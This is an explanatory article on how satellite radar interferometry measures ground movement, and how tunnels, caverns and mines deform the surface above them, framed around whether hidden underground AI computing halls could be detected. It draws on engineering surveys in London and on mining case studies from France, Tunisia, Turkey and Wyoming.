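# Satellite radar interferometry of ground deformation from tunneling and underground excavation

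## How satellite radar measures ground movement

Satellite radar interferometry (InSAR) measures ground movement from orbit by comparing radar images of the same place taken on different dates. Over firm or built-up ground, it can detect shifts of a few millimetres from about 800 kilometres away. Geologists use it to study earthquakes, volcanoes, glaciers and land that sinks over mines and tunnels.

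A newer concern is that a state might put AI computers underground, out of view of cameras. Radar satellites have been recording the ground since the early 1990s, so the digging might show up in their archives years later.

InSAR can reveal a buried hall only through the hall's effect on the ground above it, because radar pulses bounce off the surface or just below it. Their depth depends on the wavelength and the electrical properties of the soil, as Meyer (2025) explains in *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar*. In 2025 two Italian researchers, Corrado Malanga and Filippo Biondi, claimed that satellite radar had revealed shafts and chambers two kilometres under the pyramid of Khafre at Giza. Moss (2025), in *Is there really a secret city under Egypt’s pyramids?*, reports the objections that the technique reaches about two metres down in similar conditions and that, according to the archaeologist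 Sarah Parcak, such data cannot show what lies beneath rock.

### Brightness and phase

A radar satellite points its antenna sideways and down, sends out short microwave pulses and records the echoes. An antenna small enough to launch would, by itself, produce a very blurred image. At a wavelength of about 5 centimetres, a resolution of 10 metres would require an antenna about 4,250 metres long, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*. Carl Wiley, an engineer at Goodyear Aircraft, solved this problem in 1952. Each point on the ground stays in the beam while the satellite moves and sends many pulses, and a computer can combine the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. This is why the technique is called synthetic aperture radar, or SAR. Modern SAR satellites have resolutions of roughly half a metre to 20 metres.

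Each pixel of the radar image records the amplitude and phase of the returning wave. The amplitude is the strength of the echo and determines the pixel's brightness. The phase is the wave's position within its cycle, which shifts when the distance between the satellite and the ground changes.

The phase of a single radar image cannot be used to measure ground movement on its own, because it is effectively random. A pixel 10 metres across contains thousands of small reflectors, such as stones, clods and twigs, and the phase combines echoes from all of them, each at a slightly different distance. Raucoules, Colesanti and Carnec (2007), in *Use of SAR interferometry for detecting and assessing ground subsidence*, describe how a second image makes it possible to remove the random part. If the satellite returns to almost the same position and the reflectors are still in the same places, the random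 part is the same in both images, and subtracting one phase from the other removes it. The resulting map of phase differences is called an interferogram.

Radar interferometry depends on the reflectors on the ground staying in place. Coherence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well phase is preserved between two images, and its loss is called decorrelation. Wu and Madson (2024), in *Error Sources of Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar Satellites*, report that an interferogram probably contains nothing usable when coherence is below about 0.15 to 0.2. On a coherence map of Paris, the Tuileries gardens and the Seine have low coherence, while the streets around them have high coherence. Pairs of city images taken as much as ten years apart can still be usable. Slow movement is much harder to measure on farmland, because a few millimetres a year takes years to build up and the coherence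 does not last that long. Wu and Madson cite results from Sentinel-1, a European satellite mission, in which lengthening the interval between images from 6 to 18 days reduced coherence by 19% on average and by 31% in non-forest vegetation, while coherence in cities stayed above 0.5.

### From phase to millimetres

Suppose a patch of ground drops a distance d directly away from the satellite. The wave now travels d further on the way down and d further on the way back, so its path grows by 2d. Each extra wavelength λ of path turns the phase through one full cycle, 2π. The phase change Δφ is therefore 4πd/λ, and turning this round gives the displacement:

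d = λ × Δφ / 4π

At a wavelength of 5.6 centimetres, a full cycle of phase corresponds to half a wavelength of movement, 2.8 centimetres, and a quarter-cycle to 7 millimetres. Maps usually show each cycle as one run through the colours of the rainbow, called a fringe.

Radar satellites mostly use three wavelength bands, X, C and L, from shortest to longest. The German Aerospace Center's page *Penetration depths X-C-L* shows that in forest, X-band waves reflect from the top of the canopy while L-band waves reach the ground. Longer waves are less sensitive to movement, because the same movement shifts their phase by a smaller fraction of a cycle. Wu and Madson use the rule of thumb that a phase difference smaller than a tenth of a cycle is hard to make out in a single interferogram, although a long series of images can reveal smaller differences.

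| Band | Wavelength | Movement per colour cycle | A tenth of a cycle | Where it reflects in forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.1 cm | about 1.5 cm | 1.6 mm | Top of the canopy |
| C | 5.6 cm | 2.8 cm | 2.8 mm | Upper layers of the canopy |
| L | 24.3 cm | about 12 cm | about 12 mm | Branches, trunks and ground |

L-band also stays coherent for longer because it tolerates random movements of about 10 centimetres among the reflectors, while movements of 2 to 3 centimetres destroy a C-band interferogram.

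The moving area must also be wide enough for its signal to be interpreted. Wu and Madson say it should span about ten pixels, or about 200 metres for Sentinel-1. By the same rule, the minimum would be about 30 metres for TerraSAR-X, a German X-band satellite with 3-metre pixels.

### Line of sight

Phase responds only to movement toward or away from the satellite, along the slanted line of sight. Brouwer and Hanssen (2024), in *Estimating three-dimensional displacements with InSAR*, write the measured displacement as a weighted sum of the true movement east, north and up, here counted as positive toward the satellite:

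d(line of sight) = sin θ sin α × east + sin θ cos α × north + cos θ × up

The angle θ is the tilt of the line of sight away from the vertical, and α is the compass bearing from the ground to the satellite. The radar measures more of the vertical movement when the line of sight is steeper. The European ERS satellites of the 1990s viewed the ground at 23 degrees from the vertical and measured 92% of a purely vertical drop, while Sentinel-1, at a typical angle of 38 degrees, measures 79%. In an L-band example from Meyer (2023), a single fringe could mean 12.5 centimetres of movement along the line of sight, 14.5 centimetres of vertical movement, or 25 centimetres of horizontal movement.

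One view can't show which of these happened, but a second view helps. A satellite usually looks roughly east on its northbound (ascending) passes and roughly west on its southbound (descending) passes. Suppose a point sinks 10 millimetres and shifts 4 millimetres east, with both views at 38 degrees. On the ascending pass the satellite is to the west, so the eastward shift adds to the distance and the point appears to recede by 10.3 millimetres. On the descending pass it appears to recede by only 5.4 millimetres. Half the sum of these two measurements, divided by cos 38°, gives the 10 millimetres of sinking, and half their difference, divided by sin 38°, gives the 4 millimetres of eastward shift.

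This arithmetic leaves out north-south movement. Radar satellites fly close to the poles, so both views point nearly due east or west, and neither is sensitive to movement along the satellite's track. Two measurements cannot determine all three components of movement. In *A treatise on InSAR geometry and 3D displacement estimation*, Brouwer and Hanssen (2023) use the term "null line" for the direction in which displacement affects neither measurement. Many public data products set the northward movement to zero, and Brouwer and Hanssen show that this biases the result, mostly in the vertical.

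If the views point 10 degrees off due east and west, 10 millimetres of northward movement adds about 1 millimetre to the distance on each pass, which shows up in the sum as 1.4 millimetres of sinking. Ground around a subsiding area moves inward as well as down, so the southern flank of a settlement trough, the shallow dip above an excavation, looks slightly deeper than it is and the northern flank slightly shallower. This bias might matter for a dip of 3 or 4 millimetres but hardly matters for one of several centimetres.

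### Counting the cycles

Because phase repeats every cycle, a radar can measure that a wave has returned a quarter-cycle late, but not how many whole cycles came before that quarter. *An InSAR Phase Unwrapping Framework for Large-scale and Complex Events* (2026) states the problem formally: the data contain only the wrapped phase, a number between −π and π, and the analyst has to recover the missing multiples of 2π at every pixel.

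In C-band, each phase cycle corresponds to 2.8 centimetres of ground movement along the line of sight. If the ground drops 3.5 centimetres along that line between two images, the phase at that pixel is the same as for a drop of 0.7 or 6.3 centimetres, or a rise of 2.1 centimetres.

Phase unwrapping recovers the total displacement by working outward from pixel to pixel, assuming that neighbours differ by less than half a cycle. If five neighbouring pixels have dropped by 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6 centimetres, each step is 0.9 centimetres, which is below the half-cycle of 1.4 centimetres, and the steps add up to the right total. If the ground instead drops by 2.0 centimetres from one pixel to the next, the software interprets the phase as a rise of 0.8 centimetres, because that is the smaller change, and every pixel further along the path is then wrong by 2.8 centimetres. For ERS, Raucoules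 and colleagues put the theoretical limit at about 1.5 centimetres of vertical movement per 20 metres of ground, and noise makes the practical limit lower. A sudden local collapse can therefore be harder to measure than a broad, gentle sag.

Analysts can partly check for miscounted cycles by comparing three images. *DefoEye* (2026) describes software for Sentinel-1 data that forms the three interferograms between them. The change from the first date to the second plus the change from the second to the third should equal the change from the first to the third. If the difference is not close to zero, the software has probably miscounted a cycle somewhere. The check cannot detect atmospheric delays, because the delay in any one image enters two of the three interferograms and cancels out of the difference.

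### Sources of error

Errors in the satellite's recorded position used to tilt whole interferograms. For modern satellites, Wu and Madson estimate the effect at less than 1 millimetre a year over 100 kilometres, and most users ignore it. Terrain errors matter more. The satellite follows a slightly different track on each pass, and the distance between two tracks, called the baseline, produces a stereo effect that the analyst removes with a terrain model. With an ERS baseline of 700 metres, a 15-metre error in the model creates a full false cycle, while with a 20-metre baseline a 50-metre error adds only about 3 millimetres. Sentinel-1 has short baselines, and at 150 metres one cycle corresponds to about 74 metres of height. A 15-metre heap of excavated rock missing from an old terrain model would then look like nearly 6 millimetres of movement.

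Where a hillside facing the satellite is steeper than the angle of view, echoes from its top and bottom fall in the same pixel (layover), and behind a steep ridge there may be no echo at all. Wu and Madson expect layover on slopes above about 40 degrees for both ERS and Sentinel-1. Images taken from the opposite direction often cover the missing areas.

Water vapour in the air slows the radar wave, and this is usually the largest source of error. Wu and Madson give a typical variation of 8 to 64 millimetres between two images, and more than 120 millimetres in storms. *Calibration of imperfect geophysical models by multiple satellite interferograms with measurement bias* (2018) reports that a 20% change in relative humidity can produce a false movement of 10 centimetres. The error is much smaller for a narrow trough than for a basin ten kilometres wide, because only the difference between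 points matters and the air over points a few hundred metres apart is nearly the same. Comparing images over time also helps separate the two effects, since damp air moves on between images while subsidence remains. Free electrons in the ionosphere disturb L-band far more than C-band or X-band, mostly in broad patterns across the image.

Plant growth lengthens the radar signal's path, so a field seems to sink as its vegetation grows. *Seasonal vertical surface thaw displacement in 2018 on Samoylov Island* (Strozzi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites phase shifts of several tens of degrees for a few tens of centimetres of growth. In C-band, a shift of 40 degrees corresponds to about 3 millimetres of apparent movement.

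**Snow.** Fresh dry snow also appears as sinking ground in the radar measurements. Strozzi and colleagues quote an example in which one full false cycle of phase takes 9 centimetres of added snow in X-band, 16 in C-band and 74 in L-band. Wet snow tends to destroy coherence.

Wetting the soil can shift the radar phase by up to a quarter-cycle, which looks like ground movement of an eighth of a wavelength, or 7 millimetres in C-band and 3 centimetres in L-band. On most soils the effect is much smaller. An error that repeats with the same sign is a bigger problem, because averaging more images does not remove it. *Analyzing an InSAR short-term systematic phase bias with regards to soil moisture*, a study of 184 Sentinel-1 images of eastern Sicily, examines a bias of this kind in short-interval interferograms. The bias can reach several millimetres a year, which is also a plausible rate for slow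 sinking over a tunnel.

InSAR measures how one pixel moves relative to another, so the analyst has to choose a reference point that is assumed to be stable. If that point sinks 5 millimetres, stable ground around it appears to rise by 5 millimetres. Strozzi and colleagues used bedrock outcrops, bare rubble and an airport as references in the Lena Delta in Siberia, where nearly all the ground heaves and sinks with the seasons.

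The study by Strozzi and colleagues is also a test of several of these errors. Over the summer of 2018 they tracked the thawing ground of Samoylov Island in X-, C- and L-band and found that the island's north-western part sank by several centimetres. The three bands broadly agreed, which suggests the movement was real, since a soil moisture error should grow with the wavelength and a vegetation error should be worst at the shortest wavelength. However, poles anchored in the permafrost showed more sinking than the satellites did. Strozzi and colleagues point to variation within the pixel, because a pole measures one spot while a pixel blends that spot with its surroundings. The same blending would make a settlement trough narrower than a pixel or two look shallower than it is.

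## How an excavation moves the ground above it

Engineers surveyed ground movement above tunnels long before radar satellites existed, mainly to find out which buildings a new tunnel might crack. Their surveys and formulas give the size and shape of the movement that InSAR would have to detect above a buried hall. The surface typically sinks by a few centimetres over a large tunnel in clay, while the calculated movement over one in strong rock is a fraction of a millimetre.

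### The trough above a tunnel in soft ground

According to Cording, in *Tunneling in Chicago Clay*, the American engineer Ralph Peck worked under Karl Terzaghi, a founder of soil mechanics, supervising the soil investigations for Chicago's subway. Peck (1969), in *Deep Excavations and Tunneling in Soft Ground*, later gathered surveys from tunnels in San Francisco, Toronto, London and elsewhere. In these surveys, the dip in the surface across the line of a tunnel roughly followed an upside-down bell curve.

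Hill and Stärk (2015), in *Volume Loss and Long Term Settlement at Kempton Court, Whitechapel*, write the settlement S at a horizontal distance y from the centre of the trough as:

S = Smax × exp(−y² / 2i²)

Smax is the settlement at the centre of the trough. The width parameter, i, is the distance from the centre to the point where the trough is steepest. The ground sinks by 61% of Smax at a distance of i from the centre, 14% at 2i and about 1% at 3i, so the whole trough is roughly 6i across.

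The width depends mainly on the depth of the tunnel. In 1982 the engineers O'Reilly and New proposed the rule i = K × z, where z is the depth of the tunnel's centre and K is a width factor. *Improving the Engineering Knowledge from Crossrail Data* (Brunton, 2014) gives their values of K as 0.4 for stiff clay and up to 0.7 for soft, silty clay.

The other quantity an engineer needs is the volume loss. Soil squeezes towards a new opening before the lining can stop it, so the crew digs out slightly more soil than the finished tunnel occupies. Clay hardly changes volume in the short term, and the extra soil taken out below appears as a dip of about the same volume at the surface. Volume loss, V, is the volume of that dip per metre of tunnel, as a percentage of the tunnel's cross-section. The area under the bell curve is √(2π) × i × Smax, so for a round tunnel of diameter d:

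Smax = V × (πd² / 4) / (√(2π) × K × z)

*Optimal monitoring location for risk tracking of geotechnical systems* (Wang, Shafieezadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a tunnel 12 metres in diameter, centred 23 metres down, with a volume loss of 0.5% and a K of 0.5. The tunnel's cross-section is 113 square metres, and 0.5% of that gives a trough volume of 0.57 cubic metres per metre of tunnel. The trough width i is K times the depth, or 11.5 metres. Dividing 0.57 by 2.51 × 11.5 gives a maximum settlement of about 20 millimetres. The ground sinks by about 12 millimetres at 11.5 metres from the centre and by less than 3 millimetres at 23 metres.

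### Depth, length and timing

If a tunnel is deeper but its size and volume loss are unchanged, the same volume of settlement spreads over a wider strip. Doubling the depth halves the maximum settlement and cuts the steepest slope to a quarter.

| Depth of tunnel centre | Greatest settlement | Width of trough (6i) | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 20 mm | 69 m | 1.0 mm per metre |
| 50 m | 9 mm | 150 m | 0.2 mm per metre |
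| 100 m | 4.5 mm | 300 m | 0.05 mm per metre |
| 200 m | 2.3 mm | 600 m | 0.01 mm per metre |

The lower rows of the table apply a rule that engineers derived from much shallower tunnels. Over some deep tunnels in London, surveyors found narrower troughs than the rule predicts, which would make the settlement at the centre larger than the table shows.

Greater depth therefore makes the trough easier for radar to resolve but the movement harder to measure. By the ten-pixel rule, the trough over the 23-metre-deep tunnel is wide enough for TerraSAR-X but too narrow for Sentinel-1. At a depth of 100 metres, the trough is wide enough for both satellites, but the ground moves only a few millimetres.

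These figures assume a long tunnel, so they can overstate the settlement above a shorter opening such as a hall. The formula that Wang and colleagues use also describes the trough along the tunnel's length. For a finished opening of length L, it implies a settlement over the middle of Smax × [2Φ(L / 2i) − 1], where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A tunnel 100 metres long and 23 metres deep produces almost the full 20 millimetres. At a depth of 100 metres, a tunnel of the same length produces only 68% of the long-tunnel value, or about 3 millimetres instead of 4.5.

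The ground first settles quickly, as the tunnel face passes. When crews dug a tunnel at Whitechapel in east London, Hill and Stärk detected settlement 35 metres ahead of the face, and the direct effect of digging ended 20 to 30 metres behind it. The crews advanced up to 8 metres a day. At that pace, a point on the street would complete its direct settlement in about eight days, so a satellite that passes every six or twelve days would record it as little more than a step.

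### Why volume loss varies

The formula is only as accurate as the volume loss put into it, which depends heavily on how the tunnel is dug. Brunton's Cambridge student project reproduces a collection of case histories in which volume loss ranges from 0.27% to 2.96%.

Part of the variation comes from how close the ground is to failing. Peck uses a stability ratio for clay:

N = (weight of ground above − support pressure) / strength of the clay

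All three quantities are pressures, and the strength is the clay's resistance to shearing before water has time to drain from it. The face may collapse when the ratio exceeds about 6. Peck found that tunnellers had no unusual difficulty in plastic clay at ratios up to about 5. On the Chicago subway, the ground above pressed on the tunnel with about 206 kilopascals and the clay had a strength of 21 kilopascals, so the ratio was nearly 10. Compressed air in the tunnel pushed back with about 81 kilopascals and reduced the ratio to 5.9. At Whitechapel, Brunton's soil figures give a ratio of about 3.2 without air pressure, because London Clay is much stronger.

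**Face support.** Much of the soil moves in through the face, before there is any lining to hold it. Brunton cites measurements on a 5.6-metre tunnel at Waterloo, part of London's Jubilee Line extension, where the total volume loss was 1.1%, with about 0.8 percentage points coming from movement ahead of the lining. Using a shield or boring machine that presses on the face can reduce this movement, as can exposing less of the face at once. In Hawaii, workers dug the first Wilson Tunnel across its full width of 28 feet (8.5 metres), and soil flaking from the roof led to three sinkholes at the surface. Peck reports that once the crew switched to several small headings, settlement stayed within 1 to 2 inches (25 to 50 millimetres).

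The sooner a lining closes into a ring, the less time the soil has to squeeze in. In the sprayed-concrete method, often used for caverns and other irregular shapes, an excavator cuts forward 1 or 2 metres and the crew sprays the exposed soil with concrete, typically about 35 centimetres thick. If support is delayed, the ground can collapse. Peck describes a machine that cut a 7-metre tunnel through jointed clay at up to 40 metres a day without trouble. When the contractor enlarged the tunnel, progress fell to less than 2 metres a day and the roof began to fall before supports were in place. At one point a cavity opened more than 10 metres above the tunnel, and falling ground buried the machine.

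The order of digging also affects settlement. In 1992, engineers at Heathrow compared three digging sequences by building trial tunnels of the same size in the same clay, each 30 metres long and 21 metres deep. Digging one side of the tunnel before the other gave a volume loss of 1.05% and a surface settlement of 27 millimetres. Digging the sides as two separate drifts gave 1.15% and 28 millimetres, and digging from the top down gave 1.26% and 40 millimetres. The top-down tunnel's larger settlement came more from a narrower trough, with a K of 0.35 instead of 0.45, than from the extra volume loss.

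Ground loss also depends on the crew's skill, and Peck warned that even experienced workers need a learning period on each new job, during which losses are larger. Brunton found that most sprayed-concrete tunnels in London Clay had volume losses of about 1 to 1.1%, with no clear improvement over two decades, although the platform tunnels at Heathrow Terminal 4 had losses of only 0.5 to 0.6%. A state digging in secret would be unlikely to publish its volume loss, so an outside analyst would have to assume a range at least this wide.

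### The Stepney Green caverns

Most of these figures come from tunnels much narrower than a hall for servers and cooling equipment. The caverns at Stepney Green, where the Crossrail line under London splits into two branches, are closer in size. At their largest they are 13.7 metres high and 16.9 metres wide, with a cross-section of 180 square metres. *An Investigation of Surface Settlement and Volume Loss Associated with SCL Tunnelling* (Ssenyonga, 2018) analysed levelling surveys along three lines across them.

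Crews dug the two parallel openings, each about 125 metres long including its narrower parts, between November 2012 and August 2013. The eastbound opening lay entirely in London Clay. The westbound opening was about 5 metres deeper, and its lower half was in sandier ground that held water under pressure. Before tunnelling, contractors drilled 45 wells to lower the water, and this alone made the surface sink by as much as 4 to 6 millimetres. Ssenyonga subtracted that movement from the later readings.

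The remaining volume losses ranged from 1.2% to 2.1% and averaged 1.6%, close to the 1.5% the designers had assumed. The highest value came from the deeper tunnel in mixed ground. Ssenyonga discarded a sixth result, 4.3%, because there were too few survey points above that part of the tunnel. The wells kept running during the digging and may have added some settlement, so the true losses could be slightly lower.

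The width factor averaged 0.6 rather than the designers' 0.5, so the troughs were somewhat wider than expected. The ground between the two tunnels also sank more than the designers had predicted by adding two separate bell curves. This would matter for a complex of several parallel halls, whose troughs would merge.

Volume loss, as a percentage of the excavated cross-section, hardly depended on size. It was 1.5% at the largest section Ssenyonga analysed, equivalent to a circle 14.4 metres across, and averaged 0.86% for the 5.6-metre tunnels at Waterloo. But the larger opening has more than six times the cross-section, so it produced 2.4 cubic metres of settlement per metre of tunnel, against about 0.2 at Waterloo. On the line across the biggest openings, the two caverns together produced a settlement trough of nearly 4.9 cubic metres per metre.

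### Whitechapel and the movement after digging

At Whitechapel, another Crossrail station, surveyors kept measuring after the crews had moved on. One platform tunnel there passes 24 metres below Kempton Court, a pair of four-storey blocks of flats. The crews dug a pilot tunnel 6.5 metres across and then enlarged it to 11 metres.

Digging the pilot tunnel made the ground sink by 9 millimetres, and it sank by another 6 in the three months before the enlargement. The enlargement added 17 millimetres, and the following 17 months added 15 more. The total was about 47 millimetres, of which digging directly caused 26. Measured against the full-size tunnel, the volume loss rose from about 1.1% at the end of digging to between 1.9% and 2.0%.

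Hill and Stärk (2016), in *Long-term settlement following SCL-tunnel excavation*, followed the same spot for 29 months. The later settlement began at a rate of about 31 millimetres a year and took around 700 days to slow to less than 2 millimetres a year. They fitted it with a curve that levels off at 20.7 millimetres. That starting rate and limit imply about 12 millimetres of settlement in the first year after excavation, 3 in the second and a little over 1 in the third. An analyst whose radar images began two years after excavation would miss most of this settlement.

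Water was probably the cause. Digging changes the water pressure in the surrounding clay, which then consolidates slowly as the pressures even out. The sprayed lining at Whitechapel was not yet waterproof, so the tunnel also acted as a drain. Drainage settlement can reach much further in fractured rock, as later measurements over Alpine tunnels show. Over the tunnel at Vallance Road, near Whitechapel, the long-term trough was already about twice as wide as the one digging had caused directly. The settlement rate there fell below 2 millimetres a year after about 420 days, perhaps because sand beneath the clay let the pressures even out sooner.

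Small ground movements above a tunnel may have other causes. The ground at Vallance Road was sinking by up to 4 millimetres a year before any tunnelling, which is as fast as the late settlement over many tunnels. The surveyors' reference points also moved. One, on a low garden wall beside a large tree, rose over several years, possibly because roots were growing underneath it, and also rose and fell with the seasons. Hill and Stärk corrected for this by comparing it with a nail in a railway bridge. InSAR analysts face the same problem when choosing a stable reference pixel.

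The pilot tunnel may have reduced the settlement. At Kempton Court, enlarging it caused a volume loss of 0.7% of the newly dug area, about a third less than digging the pilot caused. But at Vallance Road the volume losses from the two stages were almost equal, at 0.98% and 0.94%, so the benefit isn't reliable.

### Why strong rock moves less

The London surveys are a poor guide to how rock moves around a hall inside a mountain. At Whitechapel, the pressure from the weight of the ground was about three times the strength of the clay, so soil next to the opening yielded and flowed inward. At a depth of 200 metres in granite, the weight of the rock above produces a pressure of about 5.4 megapascals, while intact granite often withstands more than 100. The rock around the opening mostly behaves like a very stiff spring, moving slightly inward when the excavation removes its support and then stopping.

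For a circular opening in rock under equal pressure from all sides, elastic theory gives the inward movement u of the wall:

u = (1 + ν) × σ × r / E

Here σ is the original pressure, r is the radius, E is the stiffness of the rock, and ν is Poisson's ratio, which measures how far a material bulges sideways when squeezed. In GEO5's *Classic Theory*, the engineering software uses the same quantities to calculate how far the roof and floor move, and then calculates the trough at the surface.

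If the same 12-metre tunnel were 200 metres deep in good rock, with a stiffness of 20 gigapascals and a Poisson's ratio of 0.25, its wall would move inward by 2.0 millimetres (1.25 × 5.4 million × 6 / 20 billion metres). The tunnel would lose about 0.07% of its cross-section, less than a twentieth of the average volume loss at Stepney Green.

Only a small part of that movement reaches any one point on the surface. If the opening is much deeper than it is wide, the greatest settlement from the closure is:

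s = 4 × (1 − ν) × r × u / z

In this example s is 0.18 millimetres. The trough is also very broad, with the settlement falling to half its maximum at a horizontal distance equal to the tunnel's depth. Making the tunnel deeper barely changes the maximum settlement, because the pressure that closes the tunnel grows with depth as fast as the effect at the surface fades, but doubling the tunnel's radius quadruples the settlement.

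A second effect pushes the ground the other way. Before the excavation, the floor of the future tunnel carries the weight of the rock inside it as well as the rock above. Once the rock inside is removed, the floor pushes up harder than the roof pushes down. *Reasonable mechanical model on shallow tunnel excavation to eliminate displacement singularity* (Lin, Chen and Huang, 2023) shows that the net upward force on each metre of tunnel equals the weight of the material removed, γπR², where R is the radius and γ is the weight of a cubic metre of ground. For the 12-metre tunnel in granite, this is about 310 tonnes per metre.

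The size of the resulting rebound is hard to calculate because the ground in the usual elastic model extends infinitely, and the calculated movement keeps growing with distance instead of dying away. In the granite example, the ground above the tunnel rises by about 0.2 millimetres relative to a point one kilometre away, but by about 0.4 millimetres relative to one ten kilometres away. Real ground doesn't behave like this, partly because rock usually gets stiffer with depth. Lin and colleagues solve the problem by holding the distant ground surface still in the model, which supplies the missing balancing force. *A new complex variable solution on noncircular shallow tunnelling* (2023) deals with non-circular openings, which include most large halls. It also criticises the common shortcut of calculating the surface trough from an assumed pattern of closure, which gives neat troughs but leaves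 out the change in load around the tunnel.

With a reference point a kilometre away, the 0.2 millimetres of rebound roughly cancels the 0.18 millimetres of settlement. The balance depends on the shape of the hall, the sideways pressure in the rock and the choice of reference point, but both movements are far below the few millimetres that InSAR can usually detect.

Ground movement is harder to predict in poor rock. If joints and faults reduce the stiffness from 20 gigapascals to 1, both elastic movements become 20 times larger, or about 4 millimetres each. Rock that weak may also crack and loosen around the opening, which adds settlement without a matching rebound. Even in strong rock, the surface can sink much more than elastic theory predicts if the tunnel drains groundwater or if an unsupported cavern collapses, as happens in some mines and after underground nuclear tests. Heat from the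 machines in a working hall would expand the rock and raise the surface.

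## First surveys of mines and the Nevada Test Site

In the 1990s, researchers first used InSAR to study excavations in places where the underground rock had already failed, such as coal mines and nuclear test sites. Most of their images came from ERS-1 and ERS-2, the European C-band satellites. According to Raucoules and colleagues, the ERS archive starts in spring 1992 and has one image every 35 days, with a gap during 1994. A mine might have only a handful of usable image pairs, and analysts often had to judge the movement from a single interferogram.

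### Why longwall mines sink so far

In longwall mining, a machine shears coal from a face that can be several hundred metres long. Hydraulic props hold up the roof over the machine and its crew. As the face advances, the props move with it and the roof behind them falls into the space where the coal was. The layers above then sag onto the rubble, and the sag reaches the surface.

A rule of thumb from British coalfields is that a point on the surface sinks when coal is mined inside a circle below it, with a radius of about 0.7 times the depth of the seam. If the miners take all the coal in that circle, the point can sink by as much as 90% of the seam's thickness. For a seam 2.5 metres thick and 200 metres down, the circle is 280 metres across and the ground can drop by up to 2.25 metres. A coalface that advances 10 metres a day crosses the circle in four weeks, and most of the sinking happens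 in that time.

InSAR measures such large movements poorly. In this example the ground level changes by 2.25 metres between the middle of the trough and its edge, about 280 metres away, an average of 16 centimetres per 20-metre ERS pixel. That is far beyond the unwrapping limit of about 1.5 centimetres per pixel in C-band, or 6 in L-band. The radar signal also loses coherence where the ground cracks and tilts. An analyst might see clear fringes around the rim of the trough and only noise in the middle.

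A large collapse at the Solvay Mine in Wyoming on 3 February 1995 registered as a magnitude 5.2 seismic event. *Identification of mine collapses, explosions and earthquakes using INSAR* (1998), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, compared ERS images from before and after the collapse. The shortest interval available was 548 days, but coherence was still good enough to make a deformation map, which showed the collapse and some smaller movements near other mines. The researchers could not work out how far the ground at Solvay had fallen because the fringes there were incoherent, as their modelling had predicted.

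### Gardanne, Lorraine and Kozlu

Deeper mines produce gentler troughs that are easier to measure. By 1996, pairs of ERS-1 images had shown the ground sinking over a coal mine at Gardanne, in south-eastern France. Goel, Adam and Minet (2011) later followed the same mine in ERS images from June 1993 to June 2004, in *Ground deformation monitoring of Gardanne coal mine (France)*. The longwall panels were about 250 metres wide and the seams 2 to 3 metres thick, but they lay 600 to 1,100 metres down. By the British rule, the circle of coal supporting each surface point was at least 840 metres across, so one panel removed only a strip of it and the coal on either side still carried much of the load.

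Goel and colleagues found two troughs, where the ground moved by up to 250 millimetres over the 11 years. That is about a tenth of the seam thickness and an average of 23 millimetres a year, although the rate varied. The results agreed well with ground levelling, which had recorded between zero and a few decimetres of movement. The team used the small-baseline method to combine many image pairs, because the mine area had few persistent scatterers and its fast, uneven movement was hard to track from them in C-band.

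Vegetation was the main obstacle to interferometry in the Lorraine coalfield, on France's border with Germany. Raucoules and colleagues compared two interferograms of this partly forested, partly urban area. The C-band pair, from ERS-1, covered ten weeks in the summer of 1993 and showed several subsidence bowls, but it lost coherence over forest and farmland. The L-band pair, from the Japanese satellite JERS-1, covered nearly a year, from March 1993 to March 1994. It stayed coherent over much of the same vegetation and showed additional bowls.

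The comparison isn't quite fair. The L-band pair covered about five times as long as the ten-week pair, so some of the extra bowls may have sunk too little in ten weeks to be noticed. The images also came from different seasons, and only one suitable JERS-1 pair existed. But the longer interval should have reduced coherence, and on vegetated ground the L-band pair still did better than interferograms from a set of 15 ERS images, except those made from images taken a day apart.

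L-band is also better suited to measuring fast ground movement. SPIE's *Measuring local deformation with interferometric synthetic aperture radar* describes a JERS-1 pair from 20 May and 29 September 1995 that covers three coal mines in Turkey. Near the Kozlu mine, the ground moved about 204 millimetres in 132 days, which is less than two cycles of phase in L-band but would be more than seven in C-band. The anomalies near the mines were several hundred metres across. If the ground at Kozlu dropped by that amount over 300 metres, neighbouring 20-metre pixels would differ by about 14 millimetres, which is close to the limit for C-band but well within the limit for L-band.

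### The phosphate mines of Gafsa

In a room-and-pillar mine, miners dig out rooms and leave pillars of ore between them to hold up the roof. The surface moves little while the pillars hold, but they can weaken and fail many years later. Of the mines in these early surveys, this kind is most like a buried hall, which also depends on its roof staying in place.

Ben Hassen, Rebai and colleagues (2011), in *Phosphate mine subsidences deduced from differential interferometry (DInSAR)*, studied phosphate mines in the Gafsa basin of Tunisia. They made 37 interferograms from 17 ERS images taken between April 1992 and January 2001, using only pairs with baselines under 300 metres and intervals under 1,000 days. The atmosphere caused false patterns in many of the interferograms.

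Two patches of sinking ground appeared over the workings at Moulares, about 500 metres north of the town. Between 29 May 1992 and 14 May 1993, the ground sank by up to 7 centimetres over an area of up to 1.3 square kilometres. When the researchers visited, they found curved scarps with vertical steps of 1 to 5 centimetres. The scarps confirm that the ground above the mine had broken, but not when it broke.

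Much of the sinking area is on loose silt, where coherence fades over long intervals, and the pairs spanning May 1993 to summer 1995 were too noisy to show whether the sinking continued. Pairs of later images show no movement. The interferograms also covered three other mining centres, Mdhilla, Metlaoui and Redeyef, and showed no subsidence there. Ben Hassen and colleagues suggest that poor coherence may partly explain this. Pillars that were still holding would also produce this result, and an analyst looking for a hidden hall would face the same ambiguity.

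The cause of the sinking at Moulares is uncertain too. Ben Hassen and colleagues interpret it as a result of the mine's closure, and mention a magnitude 4.2 earthquake nearby in August 1989 as a possible trigger. But they also write that mining in the collapse zone stopped in the late 1990s, several years after the radar recorded the movement, which would mean the ground sank while the mine was still working.

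### Rising water after a mine closes

Closing a mine can also make the ground rise. Operators of a mine below the water table have to pump out water continuously, which lowers the water pressure in the surrounding rock. The rock's solid framework then carries more of the weight above it and is squeezed slightly. When the pumps stop and the water returns, each metre that the water level rises adds about 10 kilopascals of pressure in the pores and cracks. The water again supports part of the load, and the rock expands.

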